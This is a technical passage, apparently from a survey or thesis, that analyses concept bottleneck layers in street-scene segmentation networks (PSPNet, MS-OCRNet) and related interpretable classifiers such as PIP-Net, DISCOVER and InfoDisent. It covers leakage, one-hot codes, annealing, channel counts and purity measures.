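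Alshami and colleagues compared "soft" models, which pass on real-valued scores or richer representations, with "hard" models, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept. One of their datasets, PartImageNet, has just 40 part concepts for 158 classes. The soft models classified 71–75% of its images correctly, close to the 77% of an ordinary network, while the hard models classified only 9–10% correctly. Both kinds of model predicted the concepts with 98–99% accuracy. A classifier given the true yes/no concepts reached only about 12%, so training difficulties were not the main reason the hard models did poorly. Most of the soft models' accuracy must have come from information that the yes/no concepts do not contain.

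The street-scene bottleneck has 70 concepts for 19 classes, a ratio close to Pascal-Part's four concepts per class. On Pascal-Part, soft models reached 80–83% and hard models 52–70%. Leakage probably matters less in the street-scene network than on PartImageNet, but these are classification results and may not carry over to segmentation.

Information about the class can also enter earlier, when the network computes the concept scores. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that classifiers given the true concepts of each bird photo identify at most 37.5% of the species correctly, while widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, because a single annotator labelled each photo and the true concepts are therefore noisy. When the researchers restricted the network to features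 of small image patches, the accuracy they could recover from the concept scores dropped from 72% to 43%, so much of the class information had come from other parts of the image. Class information can enter the same way for the street scenes, because PSPNet had already learned the 19 classes when the bottleneck was inserted, and a late "car wheel" channel can draw on features that represent the whole car.

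Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, provided that the model still responds correctly when a person changes its concepts. Real concept sets are almost always incomplete, and a model that passes on only the listed concepts cannot recognise a reptile if nobody has labelled scales. On CUB, bottlenecks that limit leakage lose more accuracy than others as the number of concepts falls. To encourage correct responses to changed concepts, he trains models to predict the right label when all concepts are set to their true values. He reports that such models can leak and still be accurate and responsive to corrections.

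This is a good argument for allowing leakage in a practical system. A supervised bottleneck without leakage would probably do badly on traffic signs. But the argument does not support the claim that each channel carries one concept. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concept scores, but replies that the same is true of a leak-free model when the concept set is incomplete. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) instead gives the extra information its own channel and measures how often predictions change without it.

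### Switching concepts off

Even if the channels carry additional information, later layers may still use the concepts they are named after. To test this, Losch lowered all the channels related to a class to the 5th percentile of their values on the training data. He then measured what share of its original IoU each class retained. If only person-related channels carry information about people, lowering them should eliminate the person class and leave the others alone. These are some of the results for the late layer of PSPNet:

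| Concepts lowered | Share retained by the related class | Other classes with large losses |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.00 | rider 0.00, sidewalk 0.36 |
| Car | 0.00 | terrain 0.30, truck 0.44 |
| Building | 0.00 | sky 0.14, sidewalk 0.24 |
| Sky | 0.00 | wall 0.07, fence 0.25 |
| Bicycle | 0.01 | motorcycle 0.48, rider 0.57 |
| Truck | 0.76 | wall 0.54 |
| Vegetation | 0.92 | terrain 0.09, wall 0.52 |
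| Road | 0.98 | terrain 0.65 |

The named channels are clearly necessary for people, cars, buildings, sky and bicycles. Losch describes the late layer's mapping between concepts and classes as nearly one-to-one, and considers person, car, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle clean enough for further analysis. At the middle layer, the effects spread over more classes.

The exceptions are large, though. Trucks retained 0.76 when their own two channels, for wheels and windshields, were lowered, but only 0.31 when the train channels were lowered. Lowering the foliage channel barely affected vegetation but almost eliminated terrain. Road hardly changed when its only related channels, crosswalk and stone, were lowered, so the network must recognise roads from channels with other names.

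Some of the losses in other classes may be weak evidence of what the channels carry. When the network no longer recognises a building, it has to give those pixels another label, which was sky in an example from 2019. Each such pixel lowers the IoU of sky even if the network still recognises the real sky perfectly. The intervention also lowers whole groups of channels everywhere in the image, which creates combinations of scores that the later layers were not trained on. Because it lowers all the person channels together, it cannot show that the leg channel represents legs and the arm channel represents arms.

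An earlier version of the test is another hint that the exact scores matter. In 2019, Losch and colleagues set only the positive scores of the related channels to zero. In the late layer, this reduced the IoU for cars from 93.9% to 25.7%, and for buildings from 91.4% to 25.5%. Lowering the channels to the 5th percentile removed both classes completely. So a score of zero is not the same as "absent" for the later layers, which apparently also use differences between low scores.

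### Tracing errors to concepts

Losch also used the late bottleneck to look for the causes of wrong predictions. For each sampled pixel, he averaged each of the 70 channels over the 3×3 locations that the final classifier takes as input. He then grouped pixels with similar averages into clusters of mostly correct or mostly wrong predictions, and compared each cluster of errors with the nearest cluster of correct predictions. The differences indicate which concepts were too strong or too weak.

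He describes three kinds of error:

- Misread image features: the network labelled construction beacons as people with a confidence above 0.9. The skin channel was more than four standard deviations above its average, perhaps because of the beacons' colour, and the foot channel was also high.
- Conflicting evidence: the network labelled people as cars or buildings when they stood close to them. The person channels were active, but evidence from the surroundings outweighed them.
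- Missing evidence: the network labelled a clearly visible person in a doorway as part of the building. The channels for leg, torso and foot were all low, so the information was probably lost before the bottleneck.

The explanations are plausible, and an ordinary layer with 4,096 unnamed channels would not provide them. But the analysis does not reduce the errors to a few recurring causes. There were 1,105 error clusters for people, 2,833 for cars and 855 for bicycles, and the average cluster drew its pixels from only 1.3 or 1.4 images, so most clusters describe one spot in one image. Losch selected the examples and does not report how many errors are of each kind. He also does not correct the suspicious channels to see whether the prediction changes.

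A channel's name can also mislead. The skin channel responded to the beacons, which are road equipment, so anyone reading the bottleneck would wrongly conclude that the network had found skin. The beacons belong to the traffic-sign class, for which Broden+ has no specific concepts. Losch recommends adding some, which people would have to label pixel by pixel.

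## One-hot bottlenecks without concept labels

The one-hot bottleneck does not need labels for concepts such as wheels, legs and materials. Losch and colleagues train it on the segmentation task alone and allow only one channel, or a few, to be active at each location. They expect channels to specialise even though training does not assign concepts to them, because a location's content can no longer be spread over many channels.

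### How the layer works

An N×K bottleneck consists of N groups of K channels, which work side by side:

1. At each location, every group applies its own 1×1 convolution to the output of the layer before, which gives K scores.
2. During training, each group applies a softmax to its scores.
3. When the trained network labels new images, argmax replaces softmax. In each group, the channel with the highest score becomes 1 and the others become 0.
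4. The layer joins the groups into N·K channels and passes them to the next stage, as in the supervised bottleneck.

The output is strictly one-hot only if N = 1. A 2×10 bottleneck has 20 channels, and exactly two of them, one in each group, are active at every location. Two channels from different groups can therefore together represent a concept that neither represents alone. For example, if one channel responds to cars and roads and the other responds to cars and people, both are active only at locations with cars.

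At the middle layer of PSPNet, which has 1,024 channels, a 2×10 bottleneck has only 20,500 weights and biases. Training adjusts these and all later layers but leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Losch and colleagues call the layer unsupervised, meaning that it needs no concept labels. Training still uses the 19 street classes, which are the only information about what the channels should distinguish.

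A one-hot group divides the space of possible inputs into K regions, one for each channel. *Vector quantization*, an older technique, does something similar by assigning each input to the nearest of K learned vectors. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) uses it to find concepts in the token representations of a network. For an input **z** and learned vectors **e**₁, …, **e**_K, the squared distance is

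‖**z** − **e**_k‖² = ‖**z**‖² − 2**e**_k·**z** + ‖**e**_k‖²

The first term is the same for every k, so the nearest vector is the one with the highest value of 2**e**_k·**z** − ‖**e**_k‖². This is a weighted sum plus a constant, like the scores in a one-hot bottleneck.

The regions have no holes or separate pieces, because if two inputs activate the same channel, every weighted average of them does too. This makes it somewhat harder for unrelated concepts to share a channel. But when a few dozen channels divide a 1,024-dimensional space, each region can still contain very different inputs.

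### Entropy penalty and annealing

Losch and colleagues tried two ways of pushing the softmax outputs towards one-hot. In one, they kept the temperature at 1 and added the average entropy of the outputs, multiplied by λ = 0.1, to the training loss. In the other, they left out the entropy term and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.01.

Their printed formula for the temperature after t of τ training steps is

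T_t = T₀ + (T₀ − T_τ) · (1 − t/τ)^γ

With T₀ = 1.0, T_τ = 0.01 and γ = 10, this would start at 1.99 and end at 1.0, which contradicts their description. The first term should evidently be the final temperature:

T_t = T_τ + (T₀ − T_τ) · (1 − t/τ)^γ

After 10% of the schedule, the temperature is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.355. After 50%, it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.011, almost the final value. The ratio between two channels' outputs is exp(−gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their scores. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this relation to show when a softmax picks out a single item. For two channels whose scores differ by just 0.1, the schedule gives:

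| Share of schedule completed | Temperature | Output of the stronger channel | Output of the weaker channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.355 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.116 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.038 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.011 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

Early in the schedule, the channels can still change what they respond to. Later, their outputs are close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, and the following layers have to learn to work with these inputs.

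The entropy penalty has no such effect, because a network can keep a graded code despite it. If a group splits its output 95 to 5 between two channels, the entropy is 0.20 and the penalty is only 0.02. Later layers can still distinguish the 5% from 1% or 10%. If this information lowers the segmentation loss by more than 0.02, keeping it lowers the total loss.

### The argmax test

To find out whether later layers rely on graded values, Losch and colleagues measured each network's segmentation mIoU twice, with softmax in the bottleneck and with argmax in its place. These are the results for the middle layer of PSPNet:

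| Bottleneck | Training method | With softmax | With argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10 | Annealing | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| 2×10 | Entropy penalty | 75.7% | 32.9% |
| 2×50 | Annealing | 75.8% | 75.5% |
| 2×50 | Entropy penalty | 76.0% | 25.8% |

With softmax, the entropy penalty looks slightly better than annealing, but replacing softmax with argmax shows that the two methods produce different codes. A network trained with the penalty might represent a car as 0.6 in channel 1 and 0.4 in channel 2, and a truck as 0.6 in channel 1 and 0.4 in channel 3. Argmax turns both into the same code, with only channel 1 active. After annealing, removing the weaker outputs changes almost nothing, so the later layers need only the identity of the strongest channel in each group.

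The large drops probably overstate how much information the weaker outputs carried, because the later layers had never been trained on exact zeros and ones, and unfamiliar inputs can themselves cause errors. In an early-layer bottleneck trained with the penalty, the score fell to 0.1%. Labelling every pixel as road would score higher if road covered just 2% of the pixels. Losch and colleagues also report only one penalty weight, so a stronger penalty might have worked better.

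Passing the test does not show that each channel represents one concept. A channel that responds to both cats and cars can still output exactly 0 or 1. The test also does not rule out a code distributed across the two groups, since argmax leaves one active channel in each.

Other kinds of networks have the same problem when they train with soft choices and then switch to hard ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers made of logic gates. During training, each unit uses a weighted mixture of 16 gates, such as AND and OR, and afterwards it keeps only the gate with the highest weight. This switch can lower accuracy by about 3%. They reduced the gap by 98% by making hard choices during training too, with added noise, and using the softmax only to compute gradients.

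*Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) instead found annealing better. When learning logical functions, soft choices with a falling temperature reached 100% accuracy, while a method with hard choices settled early on a poor solution and stopped at 88.5%. It is therefore unclear whether annealing is best for one-hot bottlenecks, and Losch and colleagues did not compare it with hard choices during training.

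### How much the code can carry

A group of K channels has K possible states, so N groups have K^N joint states and can carry at most N · log₂ K bits at each location:

| Bottleneck | Channels | Active at each location | Possible states | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×50 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 2×10 | 20 | 2 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 3×10 | 30 | 3 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 2×50 | 100 | 2 | 2,500 | 11.3 |
| 4×50 | 200 | 4 | 6,250,000 | 22.6 |

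A 2×10 bottleneck can carry more information than a 1×50 bottleneck, even though it has fewer than half as many channels. The extra capacity comes from combinations of channels, so a reader may have to look at two channels together to understand a location. Telling 19 classes apart takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 bits, which every bottleneck size in the table can carry.

These are upper limits, because many channels are never used. Losch and colleagues call a channel active if it is above zero anywhere in the 500 validation images. In a 1×50 bottleneck with 18 active channels, the limit falls from 5.6 to 4.2 bits. The definition is loose, since a channel that is above zero at a single location counts as much as one that covers every road.

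Annealing itself may leave channels unused. The gradient that reaches a channel's score is proportional to p(1 − p)/T, where p is the channel's output and T is the temperature. If a channel's score is far below the highest score everywhere once the temperature is low, p is practically zero and training can no longer bring the channel back into use. Losch and colleagues point to similar results in methods that use a softmax to choose a network's design. Almost half the units in the logic-gate networks went unused, and Yousefi and colleagues eliminated this problem with their noisy hard choices. Unused channels are therefore weak evidence that the task needs only the remaining ones.

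### How many channels are enough

Losch and colleagues tested three sizes at the middle and late layers of both networks. The late bottleneck follows the pooling step in PSPNet, where there are 4,096 channels, and the last ResNet stage in MS-OCRNet, where there are 2,048. All scores are with argmax:

| Network and layer | Bottleneck | Active channels | Segmentation mIoU | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
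| PSPNet, no bottleneck | – | all | 77.6% | – |
| PSPNet, middle | 1×50 | 18 | 72.4% | −5.2 |
| PSPNet, middle | 2×10 | 16 | 75.0% | −2.6 |
| PSPNet, middle | 2×50 | 14 | 75.5% | −2.1 |
| PSPNet, late | 1×50 | 40 | 77.5% | −0.1 |
| PSPNet, late | 2×10 | 19 | 75.4% | −2.2 |
| PSPNet, late | 2×50 | 31 | 75.6% | −2.0 |
| MS-OCRNet, no bottleneck | – | all | 79.6% | – |
| MS-OCRNet, middle | 1×50 | 12 | 75.9% | −3.7 |
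| MS-OCRNet, middle | 2×10 | 11 | 77.5% | −2.1 |
| MS-OCRNet, middle | 2×50 | 20 | 77.3% | −2.3 |
| MS-OCRNet, late | 1×50 | 23 | 77.2% | −2.4 |
| MS-OCRNet, late | 2×10 | 17 | 77.4% | −2.2 |
| MS-OCRNet, late | 2×50 | 23 | 78.0% | −1.6 |

With 11 to 23 active channels, most of the networks lost between 1.6 and 2.6 points, and the two strictly one-hot bottlenecks at the middle layer lost 3.7 and 5.2. The only network that nearly matched its original used 40 channels. These results do not quite support Losch and colleagues' conclusion that around 20 channels are enough to retain full performance at these layers. Still, two points is a small loss when thousands of graded channels are replaced by about 20 that are on or off.

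The differences between sizes are harder to interpret. At the late layer of PSPNet, the 1×50 bottleneck scored 1.9 points higher than the 2×50 bottleneck. A lack of capacity cannot explain this, because a 2×50 bottleneck could copy any 1×50 bottleneck by keeping its second group constant. Training must have found a worse solution for the 2×50 bottleneck, perhaps by chance. The table gives one score per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so gaps of a point or two may mean little.

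In a larger sweep on PSPNet, Losch and colleagues tried one to four groups of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 channels each. They used smaller training batches, which lowered the score of the network without a bottleneck to 76.2%. At the middle and late layers, the bottlenecks came close to this score as the total approached 50 channels, and larger ones brought no substantial gain. Three groups of ten were the smallest bottleneck that retained performance, while a single group of 50 could reach 75%. These totals include unused channels, so the results suggest that a designer should provide 30 to 50 channels even if only about 20 end up active.

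The late bottleneck also helps explain why PSPNet scored only 43.0% when Losch and colleagues trained a supervised late bottleneck with a softmax. The named concepts probably did not distinguish the classes well enough once their exact scores were gone. Later layers may also learn badly from inputs that are nearly all close to zero, but this alone is unlikely to explain the low score, because PSPNet reached 75.4% with the 2×10 bottleneck, where 18 of 20 inputs are exactly zero at every location.

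Losch found that inserting several one-hot bottlenecks into the same network reduced its performance, and suspects that they let too little information through. At the edge between a person and a building, for example, a one-hot code can represent only one of them and cannot express uncertainty. He suggests a parallel channel for uncertainty, but this would reintroduce graded values, which later layers could also use for other information.

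### Match with concepts

At each layer, Losch and colleagues measured the AUiC of one bottleneck, chosen for its balance of segmentation accuracy and AUiC. On the 19 Cityscapes classes, the AUiC rose from 0.05 to nearly 0.6 at the middle layer, and from 0.1 to 0.6 at the late layer. An AUiC of 0.6 corresponds to an average matching mIoU of 0.8 per channel. *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, a short workshop version of the work by Losch, Fritz and Schiele, had reported a rise from 0.05 to over 0.4 with 25 channels at the middle layer of PSPNet.

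For the middle layer, they chose the 1×50 bottleneck in both networks. Its code is strictly one-hot, so the high AUiC does not depend on combinations between groups. But this bottleneck was the least accurate of the three sizes. PSPNet scored 72.4% with it, compared with 77.6% without a bottleneck. The AUiC of nearly 0.6 and the claim that accuracy hardly suffers therefore come from different bottlenecks. For the late layer, they chose the 2×10 bottlenecks, which lost 2.2 points in both networks.

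The published AUiC must leave out unused channels, because with only 12 or 18 of 50 channels active, counting the rest as zero would limit the score to 0.24 or 0.36. Excluding them is reasonable, since an unused channel does not confuse anyone, but the score then describes only the channels in use.

The result depends heavily on the label set. The one-hot channels matched the street classes much better than they matched the 40 parts that Losch and colleagues marked. On the 729 Broden concepts, the supervised bottleneck scored higher than the one-hot bottleneck at every layer. In their 2020 conference paper, Losch and colleagues considered the supervised version the most inspectable, though they thought the one-hot version could match it. A year later, they ranked the one-hot version first, partly because of its stability.

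That stability was 0.945 at the middle layer, compared with 0.077 for the original channels and 0.099 for the supervised bottleneck. One-hot channels have high stability by construction, and Losch and colleagues checked this by measuring a supervised bottleneck with a softmax on its outputs. Its stability doubled to 0.20 while its AUiC fell to 0.07, a third of its previous value, so stability can rise even as the match with concepts gets worse.

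### Concepts or early class decisions

The channels match the classes well, so the bottleneck may simply be labelling the image early, producing a draft of the final segmentation. If so, its channels would not explain much. For example, knowing that a car channel is active would do little to explain why the network labelled a region as "car".

The number of active channels fits this suspicion. The task has 19 classes, and ten of the twelve bottlenecks had between 11 and 23 active channels. The AUiC is also close to what a finished segmentation would achieve. A channel's contribution to the AUiC cannot exceed its plain IoU with its concept. Used as channels, the final class maps of PSPNet and MS-OCRNet with these middle-layer bottlenecks would therefore have an AUiC of at most 0.72 and 0.76 on the classes. The bottlenecks reached nearly 0.6, even though much of the network comes after them.

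The design of the two host networks makes an early class decision easy. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) attached an extra classifier to PSPNet exactly where the middle bottleneck goes. This classifier predicts the classes during training to help the earlier layers learn, and is removed afterwards. Losch and colleagues do not say whether they kept it. *Segmentation Transformer* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes OCRNet, whose ResNet-101 version has a 1×1 convolution at the same depth that predicts a rough segmentation, which later layers use to gather context. A one-hot bottleneck also applies a 1×1 convolution there, so it could learn nearly the same class detectors.

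The training task also favors channels for whole classes over channels for parts. The segmentation loss depends only on the class of each pixel, and a strictly one-hot bottleneck can pass on only one symbol per location. If it has few symbols, the class is the most useful thing to send. A separate wheel channel would use up a symbol to distinguish wheels from the rest of the car, which the loss does not reward directly. Keeping the number of channels low therefore makes the network less likely to separate parts.

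The channels that Losch and colleagues show from the late layer of MS-OCRNet also look like classes. Separate channels respond to roads, buildings, people and riders. A rider is a person on a bicycle or motorcycle, so a code built from simpler concepts could represent riders by combining a person channel with a bicycle channel nearby. Losch and colleagues call the separate rider channel an interesting redundancy and suggest that combining channels this way would make it harder to tell whether a pixel belongs to a person or a rider.

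However, early classification cannot be the whole explanation. A fifth channel in the same layer responds to two classes, bicycles and motorcycles. At the middle layer of MS-OCRNet, the 1×50 bottleneck had only 12 active channels. If later layers gave each channel a fixed class, at least seven of the 19 classes would never appear in the output, and the segmentation mIoU could be at most 12/19 = 63.2%. The network reached 75.9%, so the later layers must have separated some classes by looking at surrounding locations, provided that all their information came through the bottleneck. That condition may not hold for MS-OCRNet, because the rough segmentation could bypass the bottleneck if it uses the values from before it.

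If the later layers do combine codes from different locations, the channels' names explain only part of the network's decision. Marcos et al. (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, raise this objection to semantic bottleneck networks in general. They note that these networks lose negligible accuracy, but that the layers between the bottleneck and the output are highly non-linear, which makes them hard to study.

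The concepts a network learns can depend on its task. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) trained a network to predict the sum of two handwritten digits, and the concepts it learned without labels matched the digits instead of the sums. The images that most activated each concept showed the same digit twice. The concept for 4 was therefore not a simple detector of the sum 8, which would also respond to a 3 and a 5. The method was not a one-hot bottleneck, but it shows that training on the final answers alone can produce concepts simpler than the answers themselves. In the same work, many concepts learned from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos, matched groups of its classes, such as flowers or aquatic animals.

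Losch and colleagues observe that the channels align early with the output classes. They see this as a clue to how segmentation networks work rather than as a failure. They suggest that the output moves closer to the class labels at each stage, and that the meaning of the channels is refined between the middle and late layers but doesn't really change. They also argue that an unsupervised bottleneck gives easy access to the concepts a network has learned by itself, and that this is more effective than forcing chosen concepts onto it.

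The first part of this reading is plausible because the layers before the bottleneck were frozen, so they must already have contained the class information. But the bottleneck learned which parts of that information to pass on, and its training rewarded class distinctions. The bottleneck can therefore show that roads and buildings are easy to tell apart at the middle layer, but not that the original network had no representation of wheels there, since a bottleneck with 12 or 18 active channels may have left them out.

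Whether the one-hot bottleneck succeeds thus depends on its purpose. Many of its channels match concepts that people can name and mark well, such as road, building and person, but it is much less useful for tracing a decision back to parts and materials. To measure how much of the decision is already made at the bottleneck, one could assign each channel the class it most often covers and label the images using only this lookup table. If the resulting segmentation mIoU were close to the full network's, the later layers would be adding little.

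Finding parts without pixel labels probably requires another training signal. *Show and Tell* (2025) also uses a 1×1 convolution with one output channel per concept, but trains it to reproduce similarity scores between places in the image and a list of concepts. People still choose the concepts in advance, as in the supervised bottleneck, and several channels can be active at the same time.

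## Competition between channels in image classifiers

An image classifier gives one label to the whole picture, so it can combine evidence from many locations even if each location activates only one channel. For example, a red throat at one location and a striped wing at another can together identify a bird species. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) built a classifier, *PIP-Net*, that works this way.

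Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net to fix a weakness of ProtoPNet, a 2019 classifier that compares image patches with stored patterns called prototypes. ProtoPNet's training pulls images of the same class towards the same prototypes. In the researchers' example, cartoon pictures belong to one class if they contain a sun or a dog, and ProtoPNet could learn a single prototype for both. A one-hot bottleneck trained only on class labels has a similar problem, so PIP-Net adds a training signal that does not depend on the labels.

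### From patches to a class score

PIP-Net has no inserted bottleneck layer. It uses the last channels of an existing network, either the 768 of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a fairly recent convolutional network, or the 2,048 of ResNet-50. It classifies a photo in four steps:

1. The network turns the photo into a grid of locations, 26 × 26 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, with one score per channel at each location.
2. A softmax over the channels turns the scores at location (h, w) into values z_{h,w,d} that add up to 1.
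3. Max-pooling keeps each channel's highest value anywhere in the photo, p_d = max z_{h,w,d}.
4. The score of class k is o_k = Σ_d p_d ω_{d,k}, where no weight ω_{d,k} is negative.

Suppose there are four channels, and their scores on a patch with a red throat are 4, 1, 0 and 0. The softmax gives 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. If channel 1 has no higher value elsewhere in the photo, p₁ = 0.92. Suppose also that channel 2 reaches 0.80 on a striped wing. A species with weights of 3 and 2 for these channels gets 0.92 × 3 + 0.80 × 2 = 4.36 from them. A part can never lower a species' score. Max-pooling discards the number of times a part occurs, so PIP-Net cannot tell apart classes that differ only in that number.

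### Training with two views

During training, Nauta and colleagues make two altered versions of each photo that people would still consider similar. The alignment loss compares the channel values of the same patch in both versions, z′ and z″, on a grid of H × W locations:

L_A = −(1/HW) Σ_{h,w} ln(z′_{h,w} · z″_{h,w})

If the throat patch has scores of 3, 2, 0 and 0 in the other version, its channel values are 0.68, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03. The dot product of the two versions' channel values is 0.64, so the patch contributes −ln 0.64 = 0.45 to the loss. The loss is zero only if both versions put a value of 1 on the same channel. If both versions split their output equally between the same two channels, the loss is still 0.69.

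The loss therefore also pushes the channels towards a one-hot code, without temperature annealing. A split of 95 to 5 gives a loss of 0.10, compared with 0.02 under the entropy penalty that Losch and colleagues tried. Nauta and colleagues also multiply the alignment loss by 5 and the classification loss by 2.

The alignment loss would also be zero if one channel were active on every patch of every photo. To prevent this, another loss checks that each of the D channels appears somewhere in every batch of photos:

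L_T = −(1/D) Σ_d ln(tanh(Σ_b p_{b,d}) + ε)

Here p_{b,d} is the pooled value of channel d for photo b, and ε is a tiny constant. A channel whose values add up to 0.01 over the batch contributes 4.6 to the sum over channels, compared with 0.27 for a total of 1 and only 0.005 for a total of 3. The loss thus penalises channels that are inactive across the batch but hardly distinguishes rare parts from common ones.

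Nauta and colleagues train with these two losses alone for ten passes through the photos, then add the classification loss for another 60. In the second phase they replace each class score o_k with ln(o_k² + 1) before the usual softmax, so the probability of class k becomes (o_k² + 1) / Σ_j (o_j² + 1). For scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, an ordinary softmax would give the middle class 98%, and lowering the other two scores would barely reduce the loss. The modified version gives it 85%, so removing unnecessary weights can reduce the loss more.

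### Accuracy and purity on birds

To measure purity, Nauta and colleagues take the ten photos in which a channel has its highest values and cut a 32 × 32 pixel patch from each. The CUB bird photos have marked centres for 15 body parts. A channel's purity is the share of its ten patches that contain the centre of the part most common among them.

Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, measured the accuracy of the ordinary networks, which allows this comparison on CUB:

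| Network | Accuracy | Channels or prototypes kept | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 83.8% | – | – |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 495 of 768 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.2% | – | – |
| PIP-Net with ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 of 2,048 | 0.63 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 0.44 |

With ConvNeXt-Tiny, competition between channels does not reduce accuracy on birds, but it does on other images. On photos of 196 car models, PIP-Net reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the ordinary network. On PartImageNet, PIP-Net reached 85% with 262 channels, compared with 91% for the ordinary network.

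Purity is lenient because a patch on a bird's head can contain the centres of several parts, and ten patches show little about a channel's weaker responses. It can also be too strict, since a channel that responds to anything bright blue gets a low score even though a person could name the concept. The PartImageNet result is stronger evidence in one respect, because Nauta and colleagues included every patch on which a channel exceeded 0.5. On average, 92% of a channel's patches overlapped the same kind of part.

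The number of remaining weights shows how specialised the channels are. For birds, 99.3% of the 768 × 200 weights in the final layer are zero. That leaves about 1,075 weights for 495 channels, so each channel contributes to only about two species on average. For a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds, about 170 weights remain for 172 channels, so nearly every channel contributes to a single breed. A channel that matches a body part can still be close to a class detector, for example if it responds only to the face of one breed.

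### Where the purity comes from

In their main results, Nauta and colleagues do not test the softmax and the two additional losses separately. They do report purity after the first training phase, before the network has seen the birds' species labels. It was 0.61 with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.29 with ResNet-50, both already trained to classify other photos. Training on the species labels then raised the purity of both by about 0.3.

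Part of this rise may come from selection. The first phase can also produce channels for leaves or sky, which match no body part. A classifier can drop these channels by setting their weights to zero, which would raise the average purity without changing what any channel responds to.

The softmax alone cannot explain the high purity, because the ResNet-50 version has the same softmax and losses but a purity of only 0.63. Nauta and colleagues suspect that ConvNeXt's way of cutting the image into patches helps, and that ResNet-50's larger number of channels hurts. The alignment loss alone would not separate suns from dogs either, because a channel that responds to both satisfies it perfectly as long as it responds to the two versions of each patch. The loss that keeps all channels in use makes such shared channels less likely, but does not rule them out.

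### Winner-takes-all blocks

PIP-Net's channels compete only at the end of the network. Panousis and Chatzis (2023), in *DISCOVER*, instead put competition into the hidden layers. They divide a layer into blocks of, say, 16 units, and only one unit in each block passes on a value. Each unit u in block b first computes a weighted sum h_{b,u} of its inputs. A softmax turns the sums in the block into probabilities, and the network draws one winner at random according to them. The output is

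y_{b,u} = ξ_{b,u} · h_{b,u}

where ξ_{b,u} is 1 for the winner and 0 for the others. In a block with sums of 2, 1 and 0, the strongest unit wins about two draws in three and passes on the value 2. The output is therefore sparse but not one-hot, since later layers also receive the size of the winner's sum. In convolutional networks, the units are channels and each block draws a separate winner at every location.

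Gradients cannot pass through a random draw. Panousis and Chatzis therefore add random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities, select the highest result, and compute gradients as if the choice were a softmax with a temperature of 0.67. To classify an image, their trained network makes four sets of draws and averages the resulting class scores. Yousefi and colleagues' logic-gate networks use a similar combination of noise and hard choices.

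Their training loss also penalises how far each block's probabilities are from an even spread. For U units, this penalty is ln U − H, where H is the entropy, so it is lowest when all units are equally likely to win. Losch and colleagues' entropy penalty does the opposite. Favouring even probabilities may help keep all units in use, but it also makes the same patch more likely to activate different units in different draws.

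Panousis and Chatzis trained DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. They also trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on photos of places:

| Network | Units per block | Share of units active | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | no blocks | varies | 72.2% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 2 | 50% | 72.5% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 8 | 12.5% | 71.7% |
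| DeiT-Tiny | 16 | 6.2% | 71.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 24 | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-18 | no blocks | varies | 52.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 50% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 25% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 12.5% | 49.5% |

The transformer loses only 1.7 points with 4% of its units active. A larger version, DeiT-Small, loses nothing with blocks of 12. The convolutional network is more sensitive and loses 2.8 points with blocks of eight. Panousis and Chatzis count 98% of the units in one layer of the ordinary DeiT-Tiny as active. This exaggerates the contrast because the ordinary network replaces most negative sums with small negative values, down to −0.17, and they count these as active.

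To name the units, they use CLIP to score how well each candidate word or phrase fits each image. Every unit gets the name whose scores across all images are most similar to its activations, even if that name doesn't fit. They could count correct names only in the final classification layer, where each unit stands for a known class. On ImageNet photos, 96.0% of these units received the right name in DeiT-Tiny with blocks of eight, compared with 95.0% in the ordinary network. Averaged over four sets of images, the difference was only 0.05 points.

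These percentages do not show whether competition gives units a single meaning, because they describe the final layer, whose units learn directly from class labels and do not compete. Panousis and Chatzis mainly offer examples for the competing units. For one photo, 48 of the 768 units in a layer were active. The names of the strongest included "large/fluffy white dog" and "white/cream coloured coat", but also "egret" and "blue/gray body". Having fewer active units makes it practical to inspect them all, but their names can still contradict each other.

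### Sparse pooling on a frozen network

Struski and colleagues' InfoDisent keeps a trained network unchanged up to its last grid of channels and trains only a new final part. At each location, it multiplies the list of channel values by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the list without changing distances. It then reduces each rotated channel to one number, its highest positive value minus the size of its lowest negative value. A channel with values of 0.2, 3, −1 and −0.5 at four locations becomes 3 − 1 = 2. A final layer with no negative weights turns these numbers into class scores.

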